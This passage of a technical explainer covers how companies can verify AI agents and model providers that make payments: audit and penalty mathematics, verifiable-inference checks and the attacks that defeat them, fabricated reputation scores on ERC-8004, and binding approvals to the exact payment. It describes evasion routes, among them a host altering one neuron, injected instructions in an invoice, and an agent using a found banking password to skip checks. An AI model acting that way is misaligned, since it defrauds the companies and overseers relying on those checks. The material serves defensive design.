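With q = 5%, f = 10%, d = 1 and n = 500, this is 1 − 0.995⁵⁰⁰, or about 92%. On average, the company audits 25 of the 500 payments and finds two or three of the 50 bad ones. The result depends heavily on how often the firm cheats:

| Share of bad payments | Chance that an audit exposes a bad payment | Chance of catching the firm within 500 payments |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 100% | 92% |
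| 10% | 50% | 71% |
| 1% | 100% | 22% |
| 0.2% (one payment) | 100% | 5% |

An auditor who relies on the same delivery log as the payment system will miss the shipment of empty boxes, so d can be well below 1. The company also has to wait until the firm has committed to its results before choosing which payments to audit, because a firm that knew the choice in advance would need to handle only those payments correctly.

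### The penalty that makes cheating unprofitable

Let g be the firm's gain from a bad payment that gets through, and P the penalty if the company catches it. The firm gains g with probability 1 − qd and loses P with probability qd. Cheating loses money on average if

P > g(1 − qd) / (qd)

If auditors check 5% of payments and catch every bad one they check, the penalty must exceed 19 times the gain (0.95/0.05) to deter fraud. For a $4,800 payment, that is $91,200, the same as when watchers catch 5% of frauds. If the audits expose only half of the bad payments checked, the penalty must exceed 39 times the gain.

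Nineteen is also the average number of bad payments that a firm gets through before it is first caught, if it cheats every time. The penalty therefore has to cancel out the proceeds of all of them.

The formula assumes that the company recovers the money when it catches a bad payment. A firm that runs a cheaper model keeps its savings on computing even if the company catches it, so the penalty must then exceed g/(qd), or 20 times the gain.

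### When penalties don't deter

Large penalties are expensive even for honest firms, because their agents sometimes make mistakes. If an honest firm's agent gets one invoice in 100 wrong, and the company audits 5% of invoices and charges $91,200 for each error it finds, the firm can expect to pay an average of $45.60 per invoice. It would have to add that to its price or refuse the work. Large penalties make more sense for things an honest firm can reliably avoid, such as running the wrong model.

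If a fraudster hijacks the agent with an instruction hidden in an invoice, the fraudster collects the money and the hosting firm pays the penalty. The penalty may push the firm to improve its security, but it doesn't deter the fraudster.

Penalties also can't exceed what the operator has to lose. With a 5% chance of an audit, a $10,000 deposit deters only thefts of up to about $526. An operator who is anonymous or close to bankruptcy can ignore any penalty beyond the deposit.

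An operator may need to cheat only once. A single theft has a 95% chance of going undetected, whether the amount is $4,800 or $1 million. Deterring the larger theft would require a penalty of $19 million.

### Spot checks in volunteer computing

People who ran volunteer computing projects faced similar problems decades ago. SETI@home, for example, sent radio-telescope data to volunteers' home computers, which searched it for signals from other civilisations. Some computers returned wrong results because of faulty hardware or tampering. Giving every job to two volunteers and comparing their answers would catch most errors but halve the amount of useful work.

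In 2001 the computer scientist Luis Sarmenta analysed a method that needs less computation, in which the project mixes in jobs with known answers. If a volunteer gets one of these wrong, the project bans the volunteer and discards all their earlier results.

Suppose a saboteur gives wrong answers to a share s of n jobs, and the project checks a share q. The saboteur survives with probability (1 − qs)ⁿ, so the expected number of wrong results that stand is

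n × s × (1 − qs)ⁿ

A saboteur who cheats more often produces more wrong results but is less likely to survive the checks. The saboteur does best with s close to 1/(qn), which leaves about 1/(2.718q) wrong results. At a 5% check rate, that is about seven, whether the saboteur does 500 jobs or 50,000.

This limit depends on being able to throw out the earlier results. The company could do the same only if it held payments until it finished a round of audits.

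BOINC, the software behind many later volunteer projects, checks a computer's work less often as its record improves. It counts how many results in a row from that computer have matched another volunteer's. At first, BOINC gives every job to a second volunteer as well, but it duplicates fewer jobs as the count grows. This removes most of the extra work, although a saboteur could build up a good record before submitting false results.

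BOINC projects also have to handle correct results that differ because computers round numbers differently. A project can send both copies of a job to computers of the same type, or accept answers that are close enough to each other. Designers of dispute systems for language models have the same two options.

### One random path through a model

If the company wants some evidence about every answer, it can check a small part of each computation. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, from March 2026, Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues do this by following one random path through the model. A neural network consists of layers of neurons. Each neuron multiplies the activations of neurons in the previous layer by weights, adds the results and applies a fixed function to get its own activation.

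1. Someone the verifier trusts publishes a commitment to the model's weights.
2. The provider runs the model, commits to every activation with a Merkle tree, and sends this commitment with the answer.
3. The verifier picks a random neuron in the output layer. The provider reveals its activation, the activations that feed into it and the weights that connect them.
4. The verifier recomputes the neuron's activation from these numbers and rejects the answer if it doesn't match.
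5. The verifier picks one of the neurons that fed into the first and repeats the check, layer by layer, until it reaches the input, which must match the prompt.

Testing a single random neuron would take even less work, but it often fails to detect the wrong model. Related models behave almost identically in their early layers and differ mainly in the late ones. When Anchuri and colleagues compared the base and chat versions of Llama-2-7B, the average difference grew from about 0.013 in the first block of layers to 0.267 in the last. A random neuron in an early layer may therefore pass the test even when the output came from the wrong model. A path always includes the late layers, and it ends at a prompt that the provider can't change.

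They timed both their method and zkLLM on Llama-2-7B with the same computer. The proof size for zkLLM comes from its own paper.

| | Random path | zkLLM |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Time to commit or prove | 5.8 milliseconds | 388.3 seconds |
| Time to verify | 12.44 milliseconds | 2.36 seconds |
| Proof size | about 3.4 MB | 183 kB |

Opening a value from the commitment adds about 0.007 milliseconds. Sable has since narrowed the speed gap, but committing to a path still takes far less work than proving. However, the proof reveals some of the weights.

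#### Attacks on the path test

Anchuri and colleagues tried to forge activations that would support a false output. In one attack on Llama-2-7B, they used gradient descent, the method used to train neural networks, to search for an input that would give the desired output. Over millions of paths, the average mismatch along a path never fell below 0.373. In another, they swapped the scores of the most and least likely next tokens and adjusted the activations to fit. This attack came much closer, with a smallest mismatch of 0.031.

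They also tried working backwards from the output of a tiny network that classifies irises. None of the 120 attempts passed with a tolerance of 0.0001, but 73.3% passed with a tolerance of 0.1. The verifier therefore can't allow much rounding error.

In the most worrying attack, a dishonest host could run the real model, change one neuron and compute everything after it correctly. Only the check on that neuron would fail. If its layer has 4,096 neurons, as many layers in Llama-2-7B do, one path has a 1 in 4,096 chance of finding it. A 95% chance would take about 12,000 paths, or roughly 40 GB of proof at 3.4 MB each. Checking one path and relying on a penalty instead would require a penalty of 4,095 times the gain, or almost $20 million for the invoice.

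The paper's formal guarantee therefore covers only "other-model soundness". It applies when the provider ran a different model with substantially different outputs and committed to that model's real activations. In that case, the soundness error is at most the chance that the two models' activations are too similar plus the chance that the test misses the difference. Full soundness for language models remains an open problem.

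This is a reasonable check on a provider that wants to save money, since changing one neuron in the real model's computation means running the real model anyway. It is poor protection against a host that wants to redirect a payment. The verifier also has to choose the path live, because if a hash determined it, as in the Fiat–Shamir method, the host could retry in private until the path avoided the altered neuron.

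### Running the model again and comparing

A company with its own copy of the weights can check a sample of requests by feeding each finished reply through the model in one pass. As in disputes, the difficulty is telling cheating from the rounding differences that arise when different machines run the same model correctly.

#### TOPLOC

In *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025), the provider records the 128 largest activations in the model's last hidden layer once every 32 tokens. A polynomial encodes their positions and values in 258 bytes. The verifier recomputes the activations and compares them with the recorded ones.

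Large activations are useful because rounding hardly changes them, whereas it can erase small ones. A computer stores each number as an exponent, which gives its rough size, and a mantissa, which gives its digits. TOPLOC rejects a reply if more than 38 of the 128 exponents differ, or if the digits differ too much where the exponents agree.

In tests of TOPLOC with three models, honest runs on different GPUs and software had at most 28 mismatched exponents. A short hidden instruction to praise tacos caused at least 67, and a different model caused at least 125. TOPLOC made no errors in these tests, but Ong and colleagues chose the thresholds after looking at the error statistics, so it could do worse on new hardware. They also warn that it may miss slight changes to a prompt or model, and that it can't reliably detect 8-bit arithmetic when the hardware differs.

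*INTELLECT-2* (2025) combines TOPLOC with random audits when training a model on computers that strangers contribute. Verifying a batch can be up to 100 times faster than generating it. Contributors are rewarded for valid batches and penalized for invalid ones, and they don't know which batches the validators will check.

TOPLOC has a more serious gap. It confirms that the right model processed the text, but not that the model wrote it. A dishonest host could write "pay this account" itself, run the right model over those words and send a record that passes. INTELLECT-2 therefore checks separately how the host chose the tokens.

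#### DiFR

*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) closes most of this gap by having the provider and verifier use the same random numbers. A model gives each possible next token a score, and a common way to choose a token is to add a random number to each score and take the token with the highest total. With the same random numbers, both sides should nearly always choose the same token, and in the paper's tests they did more than 98% of the time.

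Suppose the verifier's total is 4.31 for "hold", 4.30 for "pay" and 1.50 for "delete". If the provider returned "pay", rounding could explain the gap of 0.01 from the top total, but the gap of 2.81 for "delete" would be much harder to explain. The method, called Token-DiFR, averages these gaps over many tokens and compares the result with the average from honest runs.

The table shows results for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of the three models tested. A score of 1 means the method separates honest from altered runs perfectly, and 0.5 means it does no better than guessing. The scores include only settings that raise false alarms on less than 1% of honest batches.

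| What the provider changed | 300 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Used different random numbers | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Stored the weights in 4 bits instead of 16 | 0.977 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Stored the model's working memory in 8 bits | 0.587 | 0.718 | 1.000 |
| Chose tokens slightly more randomly | 0.498 | 0.498 | 0.498 |

The method detected even the last change within a few thousand tokens when the provider and verifier used matching hardware and software. Another version, Activation-DiFR, compares compressed activations and can detect 4-bit weights from about two tokens. It needs 25–75% less data than TOPLOC but, like TOPLOC, doesn't check how the provider chose the tokens.

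Somebody also has to decide which differences to accept as honest. One widely used program, running the correct model, produced differences about as large as those from 8-bit working memory. Karvonen and colleagues left that program out of their honest baseline for this model, so their results look better than they would for a customer who accepts it.

Token-DiFR tests thousands of tokens as a batch. It can show that a provider usually runs the right model, but one altered digit in an account number would barely change the batch's average.

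The company also needs the model's weights and a provider that lets it set the random numbers. If the provider refuses, the company can ask for the most likely token every time, which involves no randomness. But a dishonest provider could recognise such requests and use the genuine model only for them.

### Test tokens the provider can't see

Some private-inference methods let a provider run a model on a prompt without being able to read the prompt. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* uses this secrecy to verify the output. The user hides three extra tokens at random positions in the prompt and prevents them from affecting the rest. A trusted party has already computed the right model's output for these tokens, so the user only has to compare the provider's output for them with that result. In the tests, rounding changed this output by at most about 11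 units, while a single step of further training changed it by at least 471.

The provider can still skip part of the work. If it skips one random token in a 100-token prompt, there is about a 97% chance that it isn't one of the three test tokens. A second protocol therefore adds one of 100 secret patterns to the whole prompt, and the user tries to recover it at every position of the output. A provider that skips a token has at most a 1% chance of guessing the pattern there. But the user recovers the pattern at each position only about 99% of the time, and if errors at 128 positions were independent, an honest provider would fail the check 72% of the time.

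This protocol beat zkLLM but still took about 38 minutes to produce 100 tokens with a 7-billion-parameter model. Sable's proofs are now much faster. The hidden tokens mainly make sense for a company that already pays for private inference.

### Evidence that providers serve altered models

A 2025 audit by Gao and colleagues, cited by both *AgentProv* (2026) and *One Token Is Enough* (2026), found that 11 of 31 commercial services for Llama models gave outputs statistically different from the reference models'. Such a difference isn't proof of cheating. When Karvonen and colleagues tested five providers of Llama 3.1 8B in November 2025, two were close to their advertised settings and three differed more. At least two of those three were using an older prompt format, which probably explains much of the difference. *AgentProv* reports that providers' own hidden instructions can make honest providers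 fail text-based tests, and proposes comparing the model's choice of tools instead.

The evidence against unofficial resellers is stronger. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, tested 24 services from three popular resellers that claim to offer access to well-known models. They sent each service a set of questions and compared the answers with those of known models. Eleven of the 24 services matched a model other than the one advertised. The "GPT-5" sold by two of the resellers, for instance, looked most like GLM-4-9B, a much smaller open model.

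On services whose models the researchers knew, this test wrongly flagged 3% of honest cases and missed 5% of substitutions. At a 3% error rate, fewer than one of the 24 services would fail by mistake on average. Zhang and colleagues caution that a match doesn't prove which model a reseller used or that the reseller meant to deceive. Their results also don't show how often official providers substitute models.

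A provider trying to avoid detection would use a different model for only some replies. *API-TAIL* (2026) tests for this by measuring how surprising each reply would be if the advertised model had written it. In 13 of 16 test settings, it had at least a 69% chance of detecting a provider that substituted 10% of replies. Its false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% on each of 26 honest services. An alarm is therefore a good reason to investigate further, but false alarms are too frequent to justify a $91,200 penalty. Smaller changes to a model are harder to detect from text. In *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026), a test using eight replies perfectly separated two services running the same Qwen model at different precision, but did only somewhat better than guessing for a DeepSeek model.

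A service can also pass an identity test and still give bad answers. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, all three resellers' Gemini-2.5-flash services matched the right model, but they averaged about 37% correct on a set of medical exam questions, compared with 83.82% for Google's own service. The company should therefore audit the payments as well as the model.

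## Relying on reputation

The company can only audit an agent it already uses. When it chooses among agents it has never hired, it may have only their records to judge by. If an agent has handled 300 invoices without a reported error, and the next invoice resembles those, the 3/n rule puts the agent's true error rate below about 1%. But the record includes only the errors that clients noticed and reported, and a fraudster's invoice won't resemble the others.

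A record can also affect the operator's motives. An operator whose income depends on the agent's good name has something to lose by cheating.

### When honesty pays

Let r be the operator's profit on an honest job, and g the extra profit from cheating on one. Let δ be the value today of a dollar of profit from the next job. It is less than 1 because the money comes later and the next job may never come. Suppose that after one case of cheating, everyone hears about it and nobody hires the agent again. The operator then loses rδ from the next job, rδ² from the one after that, and so on, which adds up to rδ/(1 − δ). Honesty pays as long as

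g ≤ rδ / (1 − δ)

With a profit of $2 per job and δ = 0.95, the limit is 2 × 0.95 / 0.05, or $38. A good record doesn't protect the client if the operator can gain more than that by cheating. Diverting the $4,800 payment would gain the operator about 126 times what it would lose in future profit. Reputation alone would prevent the theft only if the operator made a profit of about $253 per invoice, with δ still at 0.95. At $2 per invoice, δ would have to be at least 0.9996, so the chance that any given job is the last could be no more than about 1 in 2,400.

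The formula doesn't include past jobs. An agent with 10,000 good reviews and an agent with ten have the same limit if they expect the same future business. The long record is still useful because it gives better evidence of competence and may attract more work. But a company that raises an agent's spending limit after every hundred good jobs may eventually set it far above the level at which the agent would gain more by cheating than by staying honest.

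The gain g must also include everything the operator can take before news of the cheating spreads. An agent with 100 open jobs and $30 to steal in each can take $3,000 at once, even though each job is under the $38 limit. If clients detect only half of all cheating, the limit falls to $19. If the operator plans to quit after the current job, δ is zero, and so is the limit.

### Evidence from online markets

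Reputation affects what human sellers earn. In a field experiment published by Paul Resnick and colleagues in 2006, an established eBay dealer sold matched lots of vintage postcards, some under the usual name and some under new ones. Buyers paid about 8% more for the lots sold under the established name. Luís Cabral and Ali Hortaçsu reported in 2010 that a typical eBay seller's weekly sales went from growing by 5% to shrinking by 8% after the first negative rating.

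Cabral and Hortaçsu also found that sellers received more negative ratings than usual just before they left the site. Some may have stopped protecting a reputation they no longer needed, although bad ratings may also have driven honest sellers out. A seller could also deliberately build a good record on small jobs in order to cheat on a large one. For example, an agent could do fifty $2 jobs well, then accept the $4,800 invoice and disappear. An average rating doesn't show how large the rated jobs were.

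An operator can also abandon a name with a bad reputation and register a new one. Cheating then costs the operator only the difference between what the two names earn. If a new name earns $1.80 per job instead of $2, the limit falls from $38 to $3.80, and it is even lower if the new name soon earns as much as the old one did. Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick argued in 2001 that when names are free, a market has to treat all newcomers with suspicion, which is unfair to the honest ones.

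Sellers can also buy good reviews. Sherry He, Brett Hollenbeck and Davide Proserpio followed Amazon products whose sellers recruited reviewers through Facebook groups. Average ratings rose for a short time. After the sellers stopped buying reviews, ratings fell and the share of one-star reviews grew, which suggests that many of the products were poor.

Even genuine reviews are of little use if buyers can't judge what they bought. A client may give five stars to tax advice that is confident but wrong, and discover the error two years later. Similarly, the resellers were popular even though their services often matched a different model from the one advertised.

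AI agents pose a further problem because the operator can change the model without changing the agent's name. Suppose an agent has 1,000 ratings that average 95 out of 100, and the operator switches to a cheaper model whose work is rated 60. The average stays above 90 for the next 166 ratings. A score based only on recent jobs would fall sooner, but some clients would still receive bad work first.

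### ERC-8004 and its registries

The main attempt to give AI agents a public reputation is the proposed standard *ERC-8004*, dated 13 August 2025. The standard's coordinators were Marco De Rossi of MetaMask, Davide Crapis of the Ethereum Foundation, Jordan Ellis of Google and Erik Reppel of Coinbase, according to RNWY, a site about agent identity. *ERC-8004* defines three registries, which are smart contracts that keep public lists.

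The Identity Registry gives each agent a number and a link to a file with its name, description and internet addresses. The entry is a token that the owner can transfer, so an operator can sell an agent's identity along with its ratings. This may encourage an operator who is about to retire to stay honest, because a clean record sells for more. But the buyer may want the record only to gain enough trust to commit one large theft.

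The Reputation Registry stores ratings of agents. In the early drafts, an agent had to authorise a client before the client could rate it. One developer who had built a test version suggested letting agents withdraw that permission if the relationship deteriorated, which would have let agents block ratings from unhappy clients. The contracts now in use don't require permission. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that anyone except the agent's registered owner or operator can leave a rating, without evidence of a payment or a job. A client can revoke a rating, but the entry stays visible, and anyone can post a reply to it.

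The Validation Registry is for the stronger methods. The agent's owner asks a validator to check a piece of work, identified by a hash. The validator might rerun the job, verify a cryptographic proof or check a hardware attestation. It answers with a number from 0 to 100, and can add a label and a link to its evidence. Since the owner picks the validator, a client has to check who gave the answer as well as the number.

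The number can also be hard to interpret. In the forum thread on *ERC-8004*, the operator of a validator that judges whether proposed actions are sensible gave an example in which the verdict is "caution" with a confidence of 0.78. The validator records this as 78, and a program that averages validation results would treat it as a fairly good mark.

According to Ethereum's page for the proposal, its designers expect outside services to work out which reviewers are trustworthy and combine the ratings into useful scores. The standard leaves validators to set their own rewards and penalties, and it does not cover payments. It also does not guarantee that an agent can do what its file claims.

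### Registered agents and active agents

The ERC-8004 contracts went live on Ethereum on 29 January 2026. *The Web4 Agent Economy* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) counted 386,665 agent identities on 26 networks on 3 August. In October, *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) still called ERC-8004 a proposed standard and put the number of registered agent identities in blockchain markets at more than 550,000. ASPERN, a website that tracks agents on blockchains, counted 2,358,039 registrations around the end of November. That would be a fourfold rise in two months, but it is based on ASPERN's count alone.

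Most of these registrations are not working agents. OB-David reports in *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?* that about 95% of agents on Ethereum had no clients on record by 9 June. Some agents may have had clients that the blockchain did not record. But when ASPERN tried on 30 November to contact 2,088 of the computers that host agents, only 279 replied successfully.

Xiong and colleagues found no confirmed deployment of the Validation Registry on the main networks up to 13 May, so clients who looked up an agent there had only its ratings to rely on.

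### Fake and empty ratings

Xiong and colleagues collected every registration and rating on three blockchains up to that date.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file that lists a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Ratings without a link to any payment or task | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Reviewers flagged as possibly coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
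| Rated agents with no ratings left after removing those reviewers | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of pushing an agent's score above 90 | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

The missing links don't prove that no job took place, since a client may not have attached a receipt. The researchers therefore checked whether reviewers on Base had ever sent the kind of digital-dollar payment that agents commonly use, and found that only 6.2% had.

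They flagged reviewers as possibly coordinated if the first money in their accounts came from the same source. A shared source doesn't prove that the reviewers are "Sybils", fake identities under one person's control, because a company that sets up accounts for its real customers would leave the same trace. The largest flagged groups also gave one agent after another the same scores and labels, which looks more like the work of a program than of many separate customers. Among agents that also had ratings from other reviewers, the flagged ratings raised the median score by 11 points on Ethereum and lowered it by about 9 on BNB Smart Chain.

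Faking a score is cheap because the registry's summary is a plain average and the contract barely limits the values. An agent with ten ratings that average 60 can reach 90 with a single rating of 390. One rating of about −155,000 would bring the most-rated agent in the study, with 1,552 ratings that average 99.9, down to zero. Even if ratings were capped at 100, the agent with ten ratings would need only 30 perfect ones to reach 90, which would cost about eight cents on Base.

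Most of these scores also protect little money so far. On Base, the median agent whose income the researchers could trace had received $0.70 in payments, though that is still 259 times the cost of a fake rating.

Later figures show little improvement. ASPERN reports that ten addresses wrote 34% of the 911,582 ratings it had read, and that 92% of rated agents had exactly one rater. Sentinel8004's *ERC-8004 on Celo Mainnet* describes 1,797 accounts behind the inflated scores of three agents on another network, Celo. Each account had made two transactions, one to receive money and one to leave a rating. The Celo findings come from a single project's own scan, so they deserve some caution.

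An operator with a bad record on one blockchain can also easily start again on another. *Trustless Agents Plus (TAP)* describes an agent that its author runs on three blockchains, where it has three identities and three separate scores, with no proof on any of them that it is the same agent. Xiong and colleagues found no significant correlation between the scores of agents registered on several chains.

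#### Counting only trust that reaches you

One defence against fake identities is to ignore the global score and follow chains of trust from people the client already relies on. In AgentValve, each participant limits how much it will entrust to certain others. A payment needs a path of these limits from payer to payee, with enough unused room at every step. It takes up that room until the payer reports on the result.

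Suppose honest participants trust a fraudster's accounts through two links, each with a limit of $10. The fraudster can create 10,000 more accounts and let them trust each other with millions, but every payment from an honest client must still pass through those two links, so the honest participants can have at most $20 at risk. In tests on Ethereum transaction data and artificial workloads, the amount at risk stayed within limits of this kind, and approving a common payment cost between 4 and 21 cents.

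The fraudster can still steal the $20. AgentValve also doesn't solve the problem of clients who can't judge quality, because they will approve bad work and free up room for the next payment. And it needs someone to choose an initial set of honest participants.

### When the agent promises a particular model

Soon after *ERC-8004* was proposed, a developer pointed out in its discussion thread that an agent's registered identity doesn't include its language model, although agents can behave very differently with different models. Someone replied that services that depend on a particular model should use a form of rerunning or attestation that can verify it, and that otherwise "it is fine to simply rely on reputation."

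Another developer objected in the *ERC-8004* thread that a model never gives the same output twice, so people will come to see the ratings as flawed. This seems too strict, because ratings can still help if the average quality stays about the same, as with a plumber who never does the same job twice. The objection is much stronger when the model itself can change, because the old ratings may then describe a different model.

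Later critics wanted a firmer separation between reputation and permission. A developer who posts as maceip wrote that "Reputation should not become permission", and that users want to authorise a known program to do one limited thing, not "Agent Alice" in general. maceip proposed that each validation entry link the person who gave the authority, the agent, a measurement of the code, the scope of the permission, and the input and output. The developer of a related set of tools agreed that those tools don't prove which model ran, and that proving this requires attested hardware or a cryptographic proof.

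So both sides accept that ratings can't establish which model an agent uses. They still disagree, mostly about how clearly a registry entry should state what somebody checked. The critics have the better case here, since a client who sees a 95 next to an agent's name can easily take it as evidence for all of these claims.

Some validators have to rely on reputation themselves. The operator of the "caution" validator argued that the system can penalise a validator for a wrong rerun, but can't objectively penalise it for a single judgement. A validator that makes judgements should instead sign and publish every verdict before the outcome is known, so that it can't rewrite its record afterwards. But an operator could still run twenty such validators under different names and advertise only the luckiest.

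### Raising the cost of leaving

If a cheating operator forfeits a deposit D as well as the future business, cheating is not profitable as long as g is at most D plus $38. To protect the $4,800 payment, D would have to be at least $4,762. The deposit also has to stay locked until the client has had time to judge the last job, since otherwise the operator can withdraw it and disappear.

Slashing the deposit requires a way to establish that the operator cheated. An early commenter in the ERC-8004 thread argued that a small deposit without a way to settle disputes is too weak for most applications. A deposit therefore doesn't remove the need for one of the stronger checks, but it can make starting over under a new name expensive, even when the name itself is free.

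If an insurer refunds the $4,800, the client is no worse off, but the operator loses nothing and may cheat again. Insurance discourages cheating only if the insurer recovers the money from the operator, or charges so much more to cover an agent without a record that abandoning a good reputation becomes expensive. An insurer that requires the operator's legal identity would probably do more than any scoring formula to stop operators from starting over under a new name.

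### Jobs that reputation can cover

Reputation is enough for small, repeated and reversible jobs whose results the client can judge soon afterwards. The operator gains little by cheating on a small job, and has more to lose if it expects repeat work. Clients who can judge results quickly will probably notice a fraud before the operator has taken much, and mistakes in reversible jobs are easy to put right.

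Many payments between agents are small enough for reputation to deter cheating. Jin and colleagues counted 11.64 million payments on Base over 30 days through x402, a protocol that lets programs pay for web services as they use them. The payments totaled $639,049, or about 5.5 cents each. If a seller earns one cent of profit per request and the discount factor δ is 0.95, its future business with a client is worth 19 cents, which is more than it could gain by taking an average payment and delivering nothing. A client who buys exchange rates this way can check them against the bank statement the next day and change suppliers if they are wrong.

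In such cases, the company's own record of an agent is better evidence than a public score, because strangers can't add fake entries to it. The company could let an agent sort incoming invoices by department and count how often a clerk has to correct it. After a few hundred invoices, the company would have a good estimate of how well the agent sorts. That estimate would be of very little use in predicting whether the operator would divert $4,800 if the agent could also make payments.

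## Tying the check to the action carried out

A bank carries out any instruction that arrives with the right credentials, without looking at proofs, attestations or audit results. The company can have excellent evidence that paying this supplier $4,800 is correct and still lose the money, because the instruction that reaches the bank may not be for the payment somebody checked.

| Failure | What happens with the invoice | What prevents it |
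| --- | --- | --- |
| An old proof sent again | The agent sends Monday's payment again on Tuesday, with the same valid proof | A number that works only once |
| A changed payee | Someone replaces the supplier's account number after the check | Evidence that covers the whole instruction |
| A policy replaced after the check | The company removes the supplier from its approved list while the payment waits in a queue | A comparison with the current policy at the moment of payment |
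| A second route to the bank | The agent finds the online-banking password in a file and pays without any check | Credentials that only the payment component holds |

The survey *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) lists "checked once, trusted forever" as a recurring cause of such failures. In one of its examples, the system checks a plugin's signature at installation and never again.

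### Old approvals and changed payees

In *Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) simulated the first two failures with signed payment permissions. A verifier that checked only the signature and expiry time stopped none of the attacks, since a copied permission still has a genuine signature. Adding a single-use nonce prevented anyone from using a permission twice with the same merchant, but not from redirecting it to another. Checking the task, agent, merchant and scope against a hash in the permission stopped redirection but not repeated use. With both checks, the verifier stopped every attack and took about 3.8 milliseconds per request at 10,000 requests a second. The perfect score follows from the design and assumes that the database of used nonces is always consistent.

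The verifier has to look up the nonce and mark it as used in one indivisible step. Otherwise, if two copies of the same permission arrive together, the verifier may find the nonce unused both times. It can delete a nonce once the permission has expired, which keeps the database small. But if it accepts permissions up to five seconds late to allow for inaccurate clocks, as Lan and colleagues suggest, it must keep nonces for those extra seconds.

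A nonce doesn't stop the agent from getting a second approval, with a new nonce, for the same invoice, so the payment system also has to mark the invoice number as paid. If the connection fails just after the company sends the payment, the company doesn't know whether the bank received it, so it should ask the bank before sending another.

To catch a changed payee, the approval has to cover everything that affects the result, including the account number, amount, currency and invoice. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) tested this with a simulated human approver, in 20 trials per attack. When approvals didn't name the exact action, attackers succeeded every time, whether they changed the details afterwards, reused an old approval or extended a permission to a new recipient. A one-time code didn't stop them from changing the details, because the code contains no information about the action.

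Tying the approval to the exact action blocked every attempt to change the details or reuse the approval. Under most of these designs, the new recipient still got through in 20% of trials, because the system asked for a new approval and the simulated approver overlooked the different name. That rate reflects the paper's assumption about human attention, but a real person who doesn't read the account number can also approve the wrong payment.

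### A policy that changes after the check

Suppose the agent's payment passes under version 7 of the company's policy. Before releasing it, the payment system correctly confirms that version 7 is still current. But a manager then publishes version 8, which blocks the supplier, a moment before the payment goes out.

*Consumer-Time Validity in Stateful AI Runtimes* (2026) describes the same race between agents that edit a shared file. While one agent waits for approval to change the file it has read, another saves a newer version. Nobody has revoked the first agent's approval, so its change passes the usual checks and can overwrite the newer work. The remedy is to compare versions and make the change in one indivisible operation, which fails if the file has changed since the agent read it.

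Checking facts separately can also fail even when each fact is true. A manager's approval may refer to one version of an invoice and the delivery check to another. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026) shows that such a combination can pass even if honest parties issued every part, so the system also has to check that the parts belong together. For records owned by different systems, the paper proposes a reservation that the system uses up in the same step as the action.

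*Mind the Gap* (2025) proposes reducing these races by rewriting the user's request. For example, "check whether the file exists, then open it" becomes "open the file only if it exists at the time of access". This helps only if the agent's tools can check and act in one step.

However, no database operation can include the bank. The company can make sure that the policy was current when the instruction left its system. *Beyond Policy Engines* (2026) notes that the verification, the release and the external effect may happen at different times, and that a hash of the policy can't show whether it is still in force. If the manager blocks the supplier after the release, the company has to ask the bank to cancel the payment.

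### Agent, request, context and policy in one proof

Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández (2026), in *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents*, put most of these bindings into one mathematical relation. The agent proves, without revealing its private data, that

R = BindPrincipal ∧ BindRequest ∧ BindContext ∧ SatisfyPolicy

The symbol ∧ means "and". The gateway, the program that decides whether to allow the request, also requires an unused nonce and a time within the permitted window. Both are part of the statement the agent proves, so an attacker can't attach a new nonce to an old proof.

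| Part | What it requires | What the prototype does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Principal | The prover knows the secret behind the agent's public identifier | Implements it |
| Request | The payment matches a published hash | Uses one hash for the agent's whole plan |
| Context | Conditions such as the delivery status match a published hash | Leaves it out |
| Policy | The payment satisfies an identified version of the policy | Checks a fixed policy with no version identifier |
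| Freshness | The nonce is unused and the time is valid | Checks it at the gateway, outside the proof |

If the relation left out the principal, another agent could use the proof. If it left out the request, the agent could use evidence for one payment to make another. The data also needs a fixed format before hashing, because a program that just joins the numbers would turn both supplier 12, invoice 3 and supplier 1, invoice 23 into 123.

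The prototype can prove some of these facts together quickly. On a desktop computer, it took about 0.35 seconds to make an 805-byte proof and 0.31 seconds to check it, including the time to start the software. But the prototype wouldn't detect the policy change in the invoice example, because its proof doesn't identify the policy version.

Its link to the request may also be weaker than the formula suggests. The proof's circuit has only 531 constraints, whereas computing the SHA-256 hash inside a circuit like this normally takes tens of thousands, so the prototype probably hashes the plan outside the proof. If so, something else has to ensure that the hashed plan is the one that passed the policy check.

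Even a proof of the complete relation shows only that a request is permitted. Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández state that a valid proof doesn't imply that the system later carries out the same request, and they leave that problem open.

### Proof of Execution

Proof of Execution, the scheme of signed records that Rhodes and Kang propose, follows an action from permission to effect. It describes each run of an agent with three objects:

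- The contract, C, states whom the agent acts for, what it may do, which version of the policy applies and when the contract is valid. A hash of the contract acts as a commitment to these terms.
- The trace, T, is a signed record of events. Each event includes a hash of the previous one, so changing or deleting an event breaks the chain.
- The replay context, R, holds what someone would need to rerun the process, such as the model version, tool definitions, random seeds and copies of outside data.

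A validator first checks that the records are well formed. It then makes five further checks:

1. The run begins with a signed permission under a contract that was valid and unrevoked at that time.
2. Every event with a lasting effect refers to an earlier "allow" decision from the gateway that covers this kind of action. The contract must still be valid and unrevoked when the event is recorded.
3. No event that follows from a "deny" decision has an effect.
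4. The hashes, signatures and order of events are consistent.
5. The inputs behind each event match the replay context.

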